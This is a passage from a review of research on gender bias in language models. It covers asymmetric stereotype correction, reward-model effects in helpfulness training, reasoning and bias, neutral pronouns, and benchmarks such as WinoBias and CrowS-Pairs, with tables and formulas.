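Early evidence of a lopsided correction came from three now-outdated OpenAI models. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of young schoolchildren, such as a pair with one sentence about a favourite doll and one about a Superman figure. They asked each model ten times per sentence to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. Their index is the average distance from the stereotyped answer, where 0 means the model always followed the stereotype and 1 means it always contradicted it.

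For GPT-3.5, the index was 0.54 for masculine sentences and 0.05 for feminine ones. For GPT-4o, it was 0.25 and 0.03. All three models always attributed a love of pink to a girl, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 always did the same with a love of blue. Fulgu and Capraro attribute the asymmetry to post-training because, they say, efforts to bring women into male roles have had no equally strong counterpart for men. However, they had no pretrained versions of the models for comparison. Their result fits the idea that gender rules are stricter for boys, since the models often attributed playing football to a girl but hardly ever attributed a love of ballet to a boy.

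Newer models differ in which asymmetry they show, if any. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated the test on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 showed the old asymmetry, although Sonnet's result was no longer significant without the three pairs that stated the writer's gender. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 showed the opposite asymmetry, and the other five showed neither.

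They also asked each model 50 times whether it is acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The average answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), were:

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 |
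| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 |

All seven gaps except Mistral's are statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 also refused to answer 16 times when the question was about abusing a woman, but never when it was about abusing a man. Repeating one question fifty times shows how consistently a model answers it, but a different dilemma could produce different gaps. When Bolzoni and Capraro replaced "abuse" with "torture", the average gap fell from 2.13 points to 0.78.

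Post-training may not be the source of this asymmetry. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments from 2016 in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman. A model could have learned from ordinary text the norm that women need protection, so an answer that favours women can still express a traditional view of them.

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, also found a gap in everyday conflicts. It used 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator describes their own bad behaviour and asks for a judgment. Ten models put the full blame on male narrators more often than on female ones, by about 23 percentage points in conflicts between partners and about 6 points in public conflicts. The partner scenarios also switched the other person's gender, so the larger gap may partly reflect more sympathy for girlfriends than for boyfriends. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the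 models tested and also scored all the answers, so any gender asymmetry in its own judgments could have affected the results.

### Training for helpfulness can widen the gap

Post-training can also strengthen a gendered pattern. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compares Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text as input, before and after instruction tuning. For images of stereotypically female occupations, the internal signal for "female" faded towards the final layers, and it faded more in the tuned version. When the tuned version received only the written names of such occupations, the signal grew instead.

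In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed experiment on reinforcement learning. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender (946 pairs) or race (1,636 pairs). In 1,737 of the pairs, the difference should not affect the answer, as in a request for cooking instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned people, then trained it for 1,000 steps to maximise its score from a helpfulness reward model.

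The reward model was itself sensitive to gender. When Demir and colleagues paired the same answer with the male and female versions of a prompt, the reward model scored it higher with the male version in 73.8% of comparisons. The male version's average advantage was 0.379 for answers the language model had written for the male prompt and 0.088 for answers it had written for the female prompt.

These figures combine two effects. Their average, about 0.23, is a general bonus for the male prompt. It doesn't affect training, because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer only with the other 15 answers to the same prompt. Half of their difference, about 0.15, is a bonus that an answer gets when scored with the prompt it was written for, and this does affect training because it rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to each gender.

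Training for helpfulness alone produced the largest gap in yes-or-no decisions about people from different groups, and the lowest accuracy on questions that called for equal treatment. When other models judged its longer answers, this model also did worst on all four criteria: the substance of the advice, how capable it assumed the person was, tone, and unrequested remarks about race or gender. BBQ, a common multiple-choice test of bias, didn't reveal the problem.

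Demir and colleagues then tried four ways of training on the matched pairs:

- Response matching penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It worked well on multiple-choice questions, but longer answers still drifted apart. A "female change management executive" acquired duties in gender inclusion that her male counterpart didn't have.
- Reward symmetrisation swaps the gendered words in an answer, scores it under both prompts and uses the average. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5, so large gaps can survive.
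- Reward expectation matching pushes the average scores under the two prompts together. The reward model's scores don't share a common scale across prompts, however, so equal averages need not mean equally good answers.
- Transformed reward expectation matching rewrites the answers to the male prompt for a woman and compares them with the original answers to the female prompt, all scored under the female prompt. It then does the same in the other direction.

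If x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ their answers, and τ the swap of gendered words, the transformed method minimises

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E is the average over the model's answers. This method earned the best marks from the judges and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. All four methods slowed the growth of the differences, but none stopped it. When the training also included prompts where gender or race should matter, the gap in yes-or-no decisions ended up as large as with ordinary training.

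This is good evidence that training for helpfulness can widen gender gaps, since the researchers tracked one model from a known starting point. The effect may be a different size in other models. The starting model treated the groups alike but was also unhelpful, so its answers had little room to differ. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, and the judges' scores combine race and gender. Demir and colleagues also had to decide which prompts deserve the same answer, which is a question about fairness as much as training.

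### Does written-out reasoning remove the bias?

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could help them detect a stereotype. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tested this with a word-sorting task. A model had to assign words about careers and families to names such as "Ben" and "Julia", and similar tasks covered 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 means every word went to the stereotyped group, and 0 means no overall lean.

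With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.413 to 0.130, but that comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed. Of the 15 stereotypes, the one about careers and families showed the second-largest drop. Reasoning did not produce a similar drop for associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative flavour of the word "cause". This suggests that the models detected a sensitive topic and adjusted their answers, rather than relying less on word associations in general.

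Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, also examined the models' internal workings. They tested five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on questions from four bias benchmarks. The questions didn't contain enough information to answer, so the right response was always "unknown". Asking the models to think step by step helped in some cases and hurt in others. On BBQ, Llama 3 8B's share of "unknown" answers rose from 43% to 76%. On a newer benchmark about gender and socioeconomic status, the share for QwQ, a model trained specifically for reasoning, fell from 85% to 68%.

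In three related models, reasoning made attention to stereotyped and counter-stereotyped words more balanced. Pearman and colleagues then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's answer from its internal state. Most probes still succeeded when the model reasoned first. The researchers conclude that the bias remained inside the model and that reasoning had only a superficial effect.

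The probe results are weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests. A model's internal state must contain information about its upcoming answer, biased or not, so a successful probe doesn't establish that a stereotype is still stored there. The researchers also acknowledge that data leakage may have inflated the probes' accuracy. The uneven results across benchmarks are more convincing. The models did best on BBQ, and some of their reasoning repeated BBQ text that wasn't in the prompt, so they may have learned when to answer "unknown" on a familiar test.

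### Neutral wording and its costs

A model can also avoid choosing a gender. When the user hasn't specified a character's gender, neutral wording avoids a stereotyped guess and allows the character to be neither a woman nor a man. Whether neutral wording makes a set of stories fairer depends on which characters become neutral.

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) examined the gender that six models gave to talking animals in 23,800 short stories. The models continued fragments in which a bear, cat or other animal said it had to go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The animal was neutral in 57.2% of the stories, meaning the model called it "it" or just repeated a phrase such as "the bear". It was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, while OLMo 3 left 85.3% neutral.

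For comparison, 1,327 people had completed almost the same story, always set at the river. In that setting, the results were:

| Writer | Neutral | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

The models wrote about a fifth fewer male animals than people did, and about four-fifths fewer female ones. Their ratio of male to female animals was about 11 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for people. The ratios would have been the same if neutral wording had replaced "he" and "she" at the same rate. Either the models use neutral wording mostly where people would write "she", or their underlying default is more masculine than that of the people in the survey.

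Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers encourage neutral wording to avoid bias, but they didn't test pretrained versions. They chose animals partly because they expected developers to have focused on stories about people at work. OLMo 3's results fit that expectation. It overrepresents women in most occupations, but it wrote more than three times as many male animals as female ones. A correction for human workers apparently doesn't necessarily extend to animals.

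Finkley and colleagues generally support gender-neutral language, but they want developers to spread genders more evenly across characters instead of relying on neutrality. At the average rate in their study, a child would hear about 46 of these stories for every one with a female animal.

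## What models expect about work, clothing, household roles and marriage

Most research on gender in language models deals with what women and men usually do. Leonardelli and colleagues came closer to testing norms by studying rules about what men should do. They took the rules from the Male Role Norms Inventory, a 49-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure belief in traditional masculinity. Its items include "A man should always be the boss", "Men should have home improvement skills" and "Men should not wear makeup, cover-up, or bronzer".

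### Masculinity norms, stated and applied

Leonardelli and colleagues tested five open models, all released before 2025, in two ways. They first asked each model to rate its agreement with every item from 1 to 7. Most models averaged at or below the midpoint of 4. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, scored consistently below it. Some smaller models scored above it, mainly on toughness and on mechanical skills such as repairing a car.

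They then used 147 short scenarios, three for each item, in English and Italian. GPT-5 drafted the scenarios and experts reviewed them. In one, a man and a woman face a difficult situation, and the model has to say which of the two probably agrees that "when the going gets tough, men should get tough". It can also answer that there is insufficient information. Each scenario has three variants:

- Clear: one of them, say the woman, talks about pushing on without complaint, and the other about slowing down to recover.
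- Ambiguous: the text contains both attitudes but leaves out who holds which.
- Control: the two discuss options and timing, and nobody mentions toughness.

In the ambiguous and control variants, "insufficient information" is the correct answer. The bias score is

diff-bias = n₁/N₁ − n₂/N₂

For these two variants, the score is the share of answers that name the man minus the share that name the woman. A model that names the man in 55% of ambiguous scenarios and the woman in 40% scores 0.15. For the clear variant, the score is the model's accuracy when the man is the right answer minus its accuracy when the woman is.

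When the scenarios were about "Person A" and "Person B", the larger models got nearly all the clear ones right. When they were about a man and a woman, every model was less accurate, and models mostly erred by attributing the norm to the man. In the ambiguous variant, models usually guessed. They chose Person A and Person B about equally often, but strongly favoured the man over the woman. In the control variant, they guessed less often and favoured the man less strongly. The overall pattern was the same in the Italian scenarios. Models favoured the man most for mechanical skills and toughness, and least for emotional restraint and hostility towards sexual minorities.

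Larger models agreed less with the norms but leaned more towards the man in ambiguous scenarios. They also answered "insufficient information" more often, so a larger share of their guesses must have been the man. For example, a larger model might name the man in 60% of scenarios and the woman in 15%. It guesses less often than the model in the example above, but its score is higher, at 0.45, and 80% of its guesses are the man, compared with 58%. The evidence on size is limited because only the two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, belong to the same family.

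The low stated agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt asked how similar each statement was to the model's "nature as an AI language model", and a 4 could mean "neutral" or "not relevant". A model might choose 4 because it isn't a man, and Mistral 7B chose it almost every time. Leonardelli and colleagues also counted refusals as a 1. Llama 3.1 70B refused 14 of the 49 items and the 8B model refused 8. Scoring these refusals as 1 instead of a neutral 4 lowered the models' averages by 0.86 and 0.49 points, so part of the apparent effect of model size comes from the scoring.

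A model's stated and applied norms can also differ without contradiction, because the ratings measure the model's own agreement, while the scenarios test its guess about who else would agree. A sociologist who rejects the norm might still guess that the man is more likely to hold it, and might be right on average. The results don't show that a model's agreement with a category of norms predicts how strongly it leans in the scenarios. Across the seven categories, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.49 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.40 for Mistral 7B, and with only seven data points, all of these correlations could easily be due to chance.

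The study is good evidence that these models associate traditional masculinity with men and rely on that association when a text doesn't settle the question. It is weaker evidence that they hold men to those norms. A test of that would check whether a model describes a man less favourably than a woman when each slows down to recover.

### Work

Work is the best-studied domain, largely because the standard benchmarks are about occupations. As described earlier, recent models writing in English often portray a larger share of workers as women than employment figures show, but their ranking of jobs by share of women still follows stereotypes. Stories in other languages can look very different.

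In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who most often does each of 12 jobs and 10 household tasks in their country. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements, and only 30 were American, so the samples weren't nationally representative. Still, the American answers correlated at 0.95 with official employment figures. The Indian answers matched the figures well for formal jobs such as engineer and doctor (0.89), but not for all 12 jobs together (0.42). Expectations also differed between countries. For example, Americans said that secretaries are mostly women, while Indians said they are mostly men.

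The researchers then put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and three models adapted to Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian languages. They also asked the models to write scripts for videos, films and other media about, for example, "an Indian person" doing one of the jobs or tasks, without specifying the person's gender. The direct answers followed the surveys closely, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. Across all eight models, the correlation was on average about 0.23 lower for scripts than for direct answers. For the general-purpose models, the average share of men rose from 44% in direct answers to 66% in scripts.

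The size of the shift depended heavily on the language of the prompt:

| Country and language | Men in direct answers | Men in scripts |
|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39.1% | 71.9% |
| Kenya, Swahili | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| United States, English | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| Kenya, English | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Nigeria, English | 43.0% | 51.3% |
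| India, English | 46.6% | 51.3% |

The eight rows of scripts average about 59%, so the headline figure of 66% seems to come mostly from scripts in local languages. The four English figures are identical, which suggests that the researchers pooled the English scripts. If so, the table can't show whether models writing in English treat Indian and American characters differently.

The percentages for direct answers are also rough, because Kazemi and colleagues converted verbal answers into numbers, counting "most often men" as 75% men. When they reduced the direct answers to three categories (men, equal, women) to match the scripts, about three-quarters of the shift remained. Three other scoring methods also produced a shift towards men, though a smaller one.

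The shift varied by job, leaving the scripts more male overall but less stereotyped in both strongly female and strongly male jobs. For the general-purpose models, the share of men among cooks rose from 16% to 79%, the largest change for any role, although the Yoruba translation had confused "cook" with "police officer". Across all eight models, the share of men rose from 7% to 38% among primary school teachers but fell from 86% to 67% among legislators, from 82% to 76% among engineers and from 70% to 58% among doctors.

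Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models learned from film and television, where men outnumber women by about three to one. UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model whose later training used conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, was the only model to shift towards women. This fits the idea that training text matters, although the shift was barely distinguishable from chance.

Asking GPT-5.1 for balanced representation lowered the correlation between its scripts and the surveys from 0.45 to −0.22, because it put too many women in the wrong roles. Asking for the country's actual demographics didn't reliably improve any model's results.

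There is strong evidence that models have learned which jobs people associate with women and men, including some differences between countries. Which gender a model will choose in a story is less clear, because that varies with the model, language and prompt. The survey question was about what people usually do, so neither the survey nor the models' answers show whether anyone would disapprove of a female engineer.

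### Household roles

The same study found a large shift for household tasks. Across all eight models, these were the shares of men:

| Task | Direct answers | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping for groceries | 11% | 50% |
| Caring for elderly relatives | 11% | 43% |
| Educating and disciplining children | 15% | 52% |
| Playing with children | 17% | 63% |
| Earning money for the household | 67% | 56% |
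| Making the family's key decisions | 76% | 70% |

A man who shops for groceries contradicts the stereotype that housework is for women. The scripts thus combine a preference for male main characters with a weaker link between women and housework than in the direct answers. The preference for male characters can hide a household stereotype, as Bayes' rule shows:

P(man | cooking) = P(cooking | man) × P(man) / P(cooking)

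Suppose 800 of 1,000 stories are about men and 200 are about women. If cooking features in 10% of the stories about men and 20% of those about women, 80 men and 40 women cook. Most of the cooks are men, even though a woman in these stories is twice as likely to cook. To find out what a model expects of women, a researcher should therefore also state the person's gender and see which tasks the model assigns.

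Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) did this in ten South Asian languages in *Purdah and Patriarchy* (purdah is the practice of secluding or veiling women). They had mT0-xxl, an open model from 2022, write to-do lists, stories and descriptions of hobbies and values. Each prompt gave the person's gender, religion, marital status and number of children, covering 48 combinations. The researchers translated the texts into English and searched them for 923 words that research on South Asia links to expectations about gender, marriage and family. To score a group's text, they multiplied each word's share of the text by a weight, which was higher for words found in fewer groups' texts, and added up the results. If "housewife" made up 2% of the text and had a weight of 3, it would add 0.06 to the score.

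The largest gender gap was in to-do lists in the six Indo-Aryan languages, including Hindi and Bengali, where women's lists scored 0.307 and men's 0.043. Women's lists featured words such as "clean", "chore" and "housewife", while men's had a weak association with "responsibility". Prompts that asked the model to remove bias barely changed the average score in these languages (0.177 to 0.174). In the four Dravidian languages, including Tamil, the most detailed prompt lowered the average from 0.125 to 0.100.

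The words themselves are convincing, but the size of the gap depends on the list the researchers searched for, which they built from existing research that covers some expectations more than others. For example, the list included stereotypes about childless women but not childless men, so it missed a Telugu text claiming that a childless, divorced Muslim man would have few interests. The study also tested only one model, which is now quite old.

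Household roles also matter when a couple disagrees. Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, wrote 29 disputes between married partners and had 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, decide who was right. In 16 traditional disputes, one partner takes the husband's traditional role, for example by insisting that the other stay at home with the children. In the other 13, the partners are equals who disagree about something like private schooling. The partners' names were typical for women, typical for men or gender-neutral, and each pair of names appeared in both orders.

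A model scored −1 for siding with the first person and +1 for siding with the second. If S(M, W) is the average score when the man comes first, the bias towards women is

B = S(M, W) − S(W, M)

B runs from −2 to 2, and (B + 2)/4 is the share of disputes between a man and a woman that the model decided for the woman, averaged over both orders. All 13 models favored women more than half the time, from 55% for Llama 2 70B to 82% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, with GPT-4o at 60%. In every model, people with gender-neutral names were favored less than women and more than men. The average share for women was highest in disputes about friends (71%) and lowest in those about money and cooking (both 59%), but each topic had at most six disputes.

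In traditional disputes, most models sided more often with the partner in the wife's role, whether that partner had a woman's, a man's or a neutral name. Levy and colleagues suggest that models treat relationships as a female domain. A simpler explanation is that the partner in the wife's role is often resisting a demand. In one dispute, one partner comes home drunk and wants sex, and the other doesn't. A model that respects consent will side with the second partner without considering gender roles. For most models, the gap between women's and men's names was also smaller in traditional disputes than in egalitarian ones, which would be unexpected if traditional roles caused the gap.

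Levy and colleagues state that their analysis takes a liberal Western view of gender roles and that they believe models should treat people equally regardless of gender, though they acknowledge that not all cultures agree. This view doesn't affect the finding about names, because swapping the names leaves the dispute unchanged. It matters more for the traditional disputes, where someone who believes husbands should have authority might consider a model biased for siding with the wife.

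They also conclude that safety training reduces the bias, based mainly on the bias falling across successive OpenAI models. Results from the other models don't support this. On the overall score, which averages the gaps between women's, men's and neutral names, the seven models with reported safety training averaged 0.38, while the four non-OpenAI models without it averaged 0.33.

The preference for women is well established for these older models, and newer tests by Si and colleagues, in which models blamed male narrators more, are consistent with this. But forcing a model to choose a winner may exaggerate a small preference, since most people would probably ask for more information before deciding some of these disputes. The evidence on who models expect to do housework is also fairly consistent when they answer directly, but depends more on the prompt when they write.

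### Marriage

In an early study, *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for 2,610 stories about couples, giving each partner an occupation but no gender. In 95% of the stories, the couple was a man and a woman. The model also tended to assign genders to the occupations by stereotype, as in a story about Sarah, a kind and gentle nanny, and Jack, a rugged miner.

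Job stereotypes sometimes conflict with the default that a couple is a man and a woman, and the model Kotek and colleagues tested usually followed the default about couples. Their prompts used every possible pair from a list of ten stereotypically female jobs, ten stereotypically male ones and ten neutral ones. About 21% of the prompts therefore paired two female jobs, such as nanny and secretary, or two male ones. If the model had followed only the job stereotypes, those stories would have had two women or two men. But only 5% of all stories had anything other than a man and a woman, so the model must have used a man and a woman for at least three-quarters of these pairs.

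Most real couples are a man and a woman, and their share may be at least 95%, so the model did not necessarily exaggerate it. But a couple of two women would be very rare in these stories even when both had jobs that the model usually gives to women.

People have a similar default. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories on their phones, most of them with word suggestions from a language model. One story began with either Joe or Sherry being happy to be marrying someone. The researchers instructed the model to suggest a partner of a particular gender, so the experiment measures the writers' preferences and not the model's default. This table gives the number of man–woman couples for every same-sex couple:

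| Person getting married | No suggestions | Man–woman suggestions | Same-sex suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | 12.00 | 11.17 | 3.00 |
| Sherry | 5.67 | 8.25 | 1.44 |

In stories written without suggestions where the partner's gender was clear, about 92% of Joe's partners and 85% of Sherry's were of the other gender. Man–woman suggestions made no significant difference. Same-sex suggestions significantly changed the stories about Sherry but not those about Joe, and writers rejected them more often for Joe. This fits the claim in precarious manhood theory that gender rules are stricter for men, but the samples were small. Only 74 people wrote without suggestions, and they were split between Joe and Sherry.

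A similar preference in training text would explain the models' default. But people often reject a model's suggestions, so removing the default from the model wouldn't remove it from what they write with its help. Even when every suggestion pointed to a same-sex couple, people still wrote about man–woman couples more often, although for Sherry the difference was no longer significant.

Rinki and colleagues examined what a model writes about people of different marital statuses. In the Indo-Aryan to-do lists, married people had the highest scores (0.206), followed by single people (0.173). A high score doesn't necessarily mean disapproval, because the word list includes praise. In the stories, the most characteristic words for married Hindu men included "love" and "happy". Those for single men included "lonely", those for divorced men included "fight", and those for single Muslim mothers included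 "isolate".

Words like these come closer to showing a social norm than a count of couples does, since they suggest that marriage brings rewards and that staying single, or having children outside marriage, brings penalties. But individual words are hard to interpret. "Lose" was characteristic of divorced and widowed women, and a widow has in fact lost her husband. "Isolate" could mean that neighbours shun a mother or that she keeps to herself. The researchers would need to compare whole stories to find out whether other characters punish the mother and whether they treat a single father the same way.

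The evidence on marriage is more limited than the evidence on work or housework. One older model shows a clear default couple, which matches how people write, but none of these studies tests norms within a marriage, such as who proposes or who changes their name. The findings on marital status come from another older model and a method that counts words without their context.

### Clothing

The best-known test of clothing is also an old one. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, studied VL-BERT, a model that fills in missing words using both a caption and a photo. They showed it people wearing an apron or a suit and hid the name of the garment in a caption such as "The woman is wearing a …". They then compared how probable the right word was with a woman in the caption and with a man:

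B = ln [P(apron | woman) / P(apron | man)]

A score of 0 means no difference, and 0.69 means the word is twice as probable for the woman. The score compares the same word across genders because "suit" might be more common than "apron" for everyone.

VL-BERT gave "apron" a higher probability when the caption mentioned a woman, and also when the caption said only "person" but the photo showed a woman. Gender made little difference to the probability of "suit" in either case. This would fit stricter clothing rules for men, but the test used only 12 photos per garment, six of women and six of men. It also measured only how expected a garment was, not whether anyone would disapprove of it.

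In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of how appearance affects a model's judgment of people. They generated 500 faces and altered one feature at a time, such as hair, glasses, tattoos or clothes, to produce about 25,000 images. Six models then chose between pairs of descriptions such as "wealthy" and "poor" or "competent" and "incompetent". Clothing style changed the answers more than any other feature, and worn or damaged clothes had a stronger effect than flattering ones. The effect was largest for judgments closely tied to appearance, such as wealth and style.

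The person's gender had a small effect compared with age. The standard deviation between groups, averaged over the 25 judgments, was 0.030 for gender and 0.075 for age. With two groups, the standard deviation is half the difference between them, so men and women differed by about 6 percentage points on a typical judgment.

These results show how models judge clothes, but not whether they treat a garment as appropriate for only one gender. Testing that would require comparing the same garment's effect on men and women, for example whether a skirt lowers the score for "competent" only on a man. The researchers also removed combinations they considered inconsistent, including certain hairstyles on men, where a norm would be most likely to show. The size of the clothing effect is uncertain too. The original images showed only the head and shoulders, while clothes needed a full-body picture, so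 some of the change could come from the different framing.

Evidence on clothing in text-only models appears thin. Srinivasan and Bisk compared VL-BERT with BERT, a text-only model from 2018, on 40 objects that most of the ten people they surveyed considered masculine or feminine. Without photos, VL-BERT's associations mostly matched the stereotypes, and most objects leaned further towards men than in BERT. But the objects weren't limited to clothing and included cats and cigars. The masculinity benchmark has an item about makeup, but its results combine that item with others about dolls, football and soap operas. Novels with the characters' genders swapped give some more examples of how models choose clothes. A direct test would use stories like the one about Daniel's skirt, with many garments and occasions, and measure how the other characters react.

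## Tests that change only one person's gender

A person swap changes only one person's gender and compares the model's outputs. It directly tests how the model would have treated that person if they had been the other gender, which counts of female nurses or male cooks in the model's stories don't show.

### A worked pair

Suppose the first input is "Daniel asked to leave work early to collect his sick child. Should his manager agree? Answer yes or no." The second input replaces "Daniel" with "Danielle" and "his" with "her". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 for Daniel and 0.90 for Danielle, and "no" gets the rest.

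Researchers often compare such answers on the scale of log-odds:

log-odds of yes = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

Daniel's log-odds are ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 and Danielle's are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. The difference is 0.81, so the odds of a yes are 2.25 times as high for the mother. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each word, called a logit. The difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" equals the log-odds, so many papers report such shifts "in logits".

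If the program always picks the more likely word, it answers "yes" for both the mother and the father, and a researcher who reads only the answers will miss the difference in how likely "yes" was for each. The probabilities show that difference, but not whether the model has learned a norm that mothers should look after sick children or only that they usually do.

One pair of names is weak evidence about gender, because "Daniel" and "Danielle" may differ in other ways, such as the typical age of people with those names. Researchers therefore average the results over many pairs, but the average can hide effects in opposite directions. If a model favours the woman by 0.8 in half the pairs and the man by 0.8 in the other half, the average difference is 0, although gender mattered every time. The average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, is still 0.8. These tests assume that a researcher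 can change someone's gender and nothing else about them, which some philosophers dispute.

### Matching a pronoun to a job

An early and influential version tested whether programs could work out whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. In one sentence, a physician hires a secretary because "he" was overwhelmed with clients. A paired sentence uses "she" instead. The pronoun refers to the physician in both, because the physician is the one with clients.

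In other sentences, grammar alone shows who the pronoun refers to. In "The physician called the secretary and told her to cancel the appointment", "her" must refer to the secretary, because a writer who meant the physician would have used "herself". The same is true of "him".

A sentence counts as pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender of most people in the job, according to US employment figures, and as anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. The bias score is the difference in accuracy between the two groups of sentences. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong links and missed ones. For three programs published between 2010 and 2017, the average gap was 21.1 points. The newest, a neural network, scored 76.0 on pro-stereotypical sentences and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones when it had to rely on knowledge of the world, and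 88.7 and 75.2 when grammar was enough.

These scores are now only of historical interest, since the programs were specialised tools and not chatbots. The test design is still used, including in the Pythia experiment described earlier. One weakness is that it takes its stereotypes from employment figures. It counts editing as a female job because 52% of editors were women, and accounting because 61% of accountants were, though many people may not think of either job as female.

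The sentences are also hard on purpose. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in ordinary documents, where programs have many other clues, the neural network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. WinoBias therefore measures what a program relies on when it has few other clues. A gap shows that the program uses gender, but Zhao and colleagues note that the lack of a gap wouldn't prove the program unbiased.

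Rudinger and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built Winogender, a similar test that also includes gender-neutral pronouns. They found that the bias for each occupation correlated with employment statistics.

### Choosing between two sentences

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write pairs of sentences about stereotypes. Of the 1,508 pairs, 262 are about gender. In one of these, an important discovery is something "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other sentence replaces "female" with "male".

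Comparing the probabilities of the whole sentences would be misleading, because some names and words are more common than others. Nangia and colleagues give the example of John or Shaniqua running into an old football friend. A model may prefer the sentence about John simply because it has seen the name more often. They therefore score only the words that the two sentences share:

score(S) = sum of ln P(u | all the other words in S), over every shared word u

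The program hides one shared word at a time, and the model predicts it from the rest of the sentence, which includes "John" or "Shaniqua". The name can affect the score only by making words such as "football" more or less likely. As in the sentence-pair tests described earlier, the result is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher, and 50% is neutral.

On the gender pairs, BERT scored 58.0%, RoBERTa 57.3% and ALBERT 64.9%. All three models date from 2018 or 2019. With 262 pairs, chance can move a score by about 6 percentage points in either direction, so the first two scores are only just distinguishable from 50%, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. The percentage also ignores the strength of each preference, so a pair counts the same whether the model rates one sentence as slightly more likely than the other or a thousand times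 more likely.

Each item in StereoSet, another benchmark from 2020, offers one option that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that makes no sense, according to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). The meaningless option helps identify models that handle language too badly for their choice between the other two to matter. Nangia and colleagues quote a StereoSet gender item in which someone's mother is "overbearing" in one sentence and "accomplished" in the other.

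Only the description of the mother changes here, not her gender, so this isn't a person swap. A model could also prefer "overbearing" to "accomplished" for a father. To find out, a researcher would need to put both words into a sentence about a father and compare the two preferences, much as the apron test did with "woman" and "man".

### Giving every job the same sentences

OccuGender also reverses the person swap by changing the occupation and measuring which gender the model chooses. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) took the 20 US occupations with the highest share of women and the 20 with the highest share of men, and combined each with 50 templates, which are fixed texts with a gap for the job. Half of the templates ask for the person's gender outright. The others are written to elicit a pronoun. For example, the sentence after "I have a friend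 who is a firefighter" could start with "He", "She" or "They".

The reason for the full combination is that wording can affect the model's choice of gender by itself. Chen and colleagues noticed that models tended to use male pronouns for people who actively did something, such as giving the speaker advice. If a test's writers always put firefighters in active sentences and nurses in passive ones, it would exaggerate the effect of the job. When every job appears in every template, the average effect of the templates is the same for all jobs:

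P(gender | job) ≈ (1/50) × sum of P(gender | job, template) over the 50 templates

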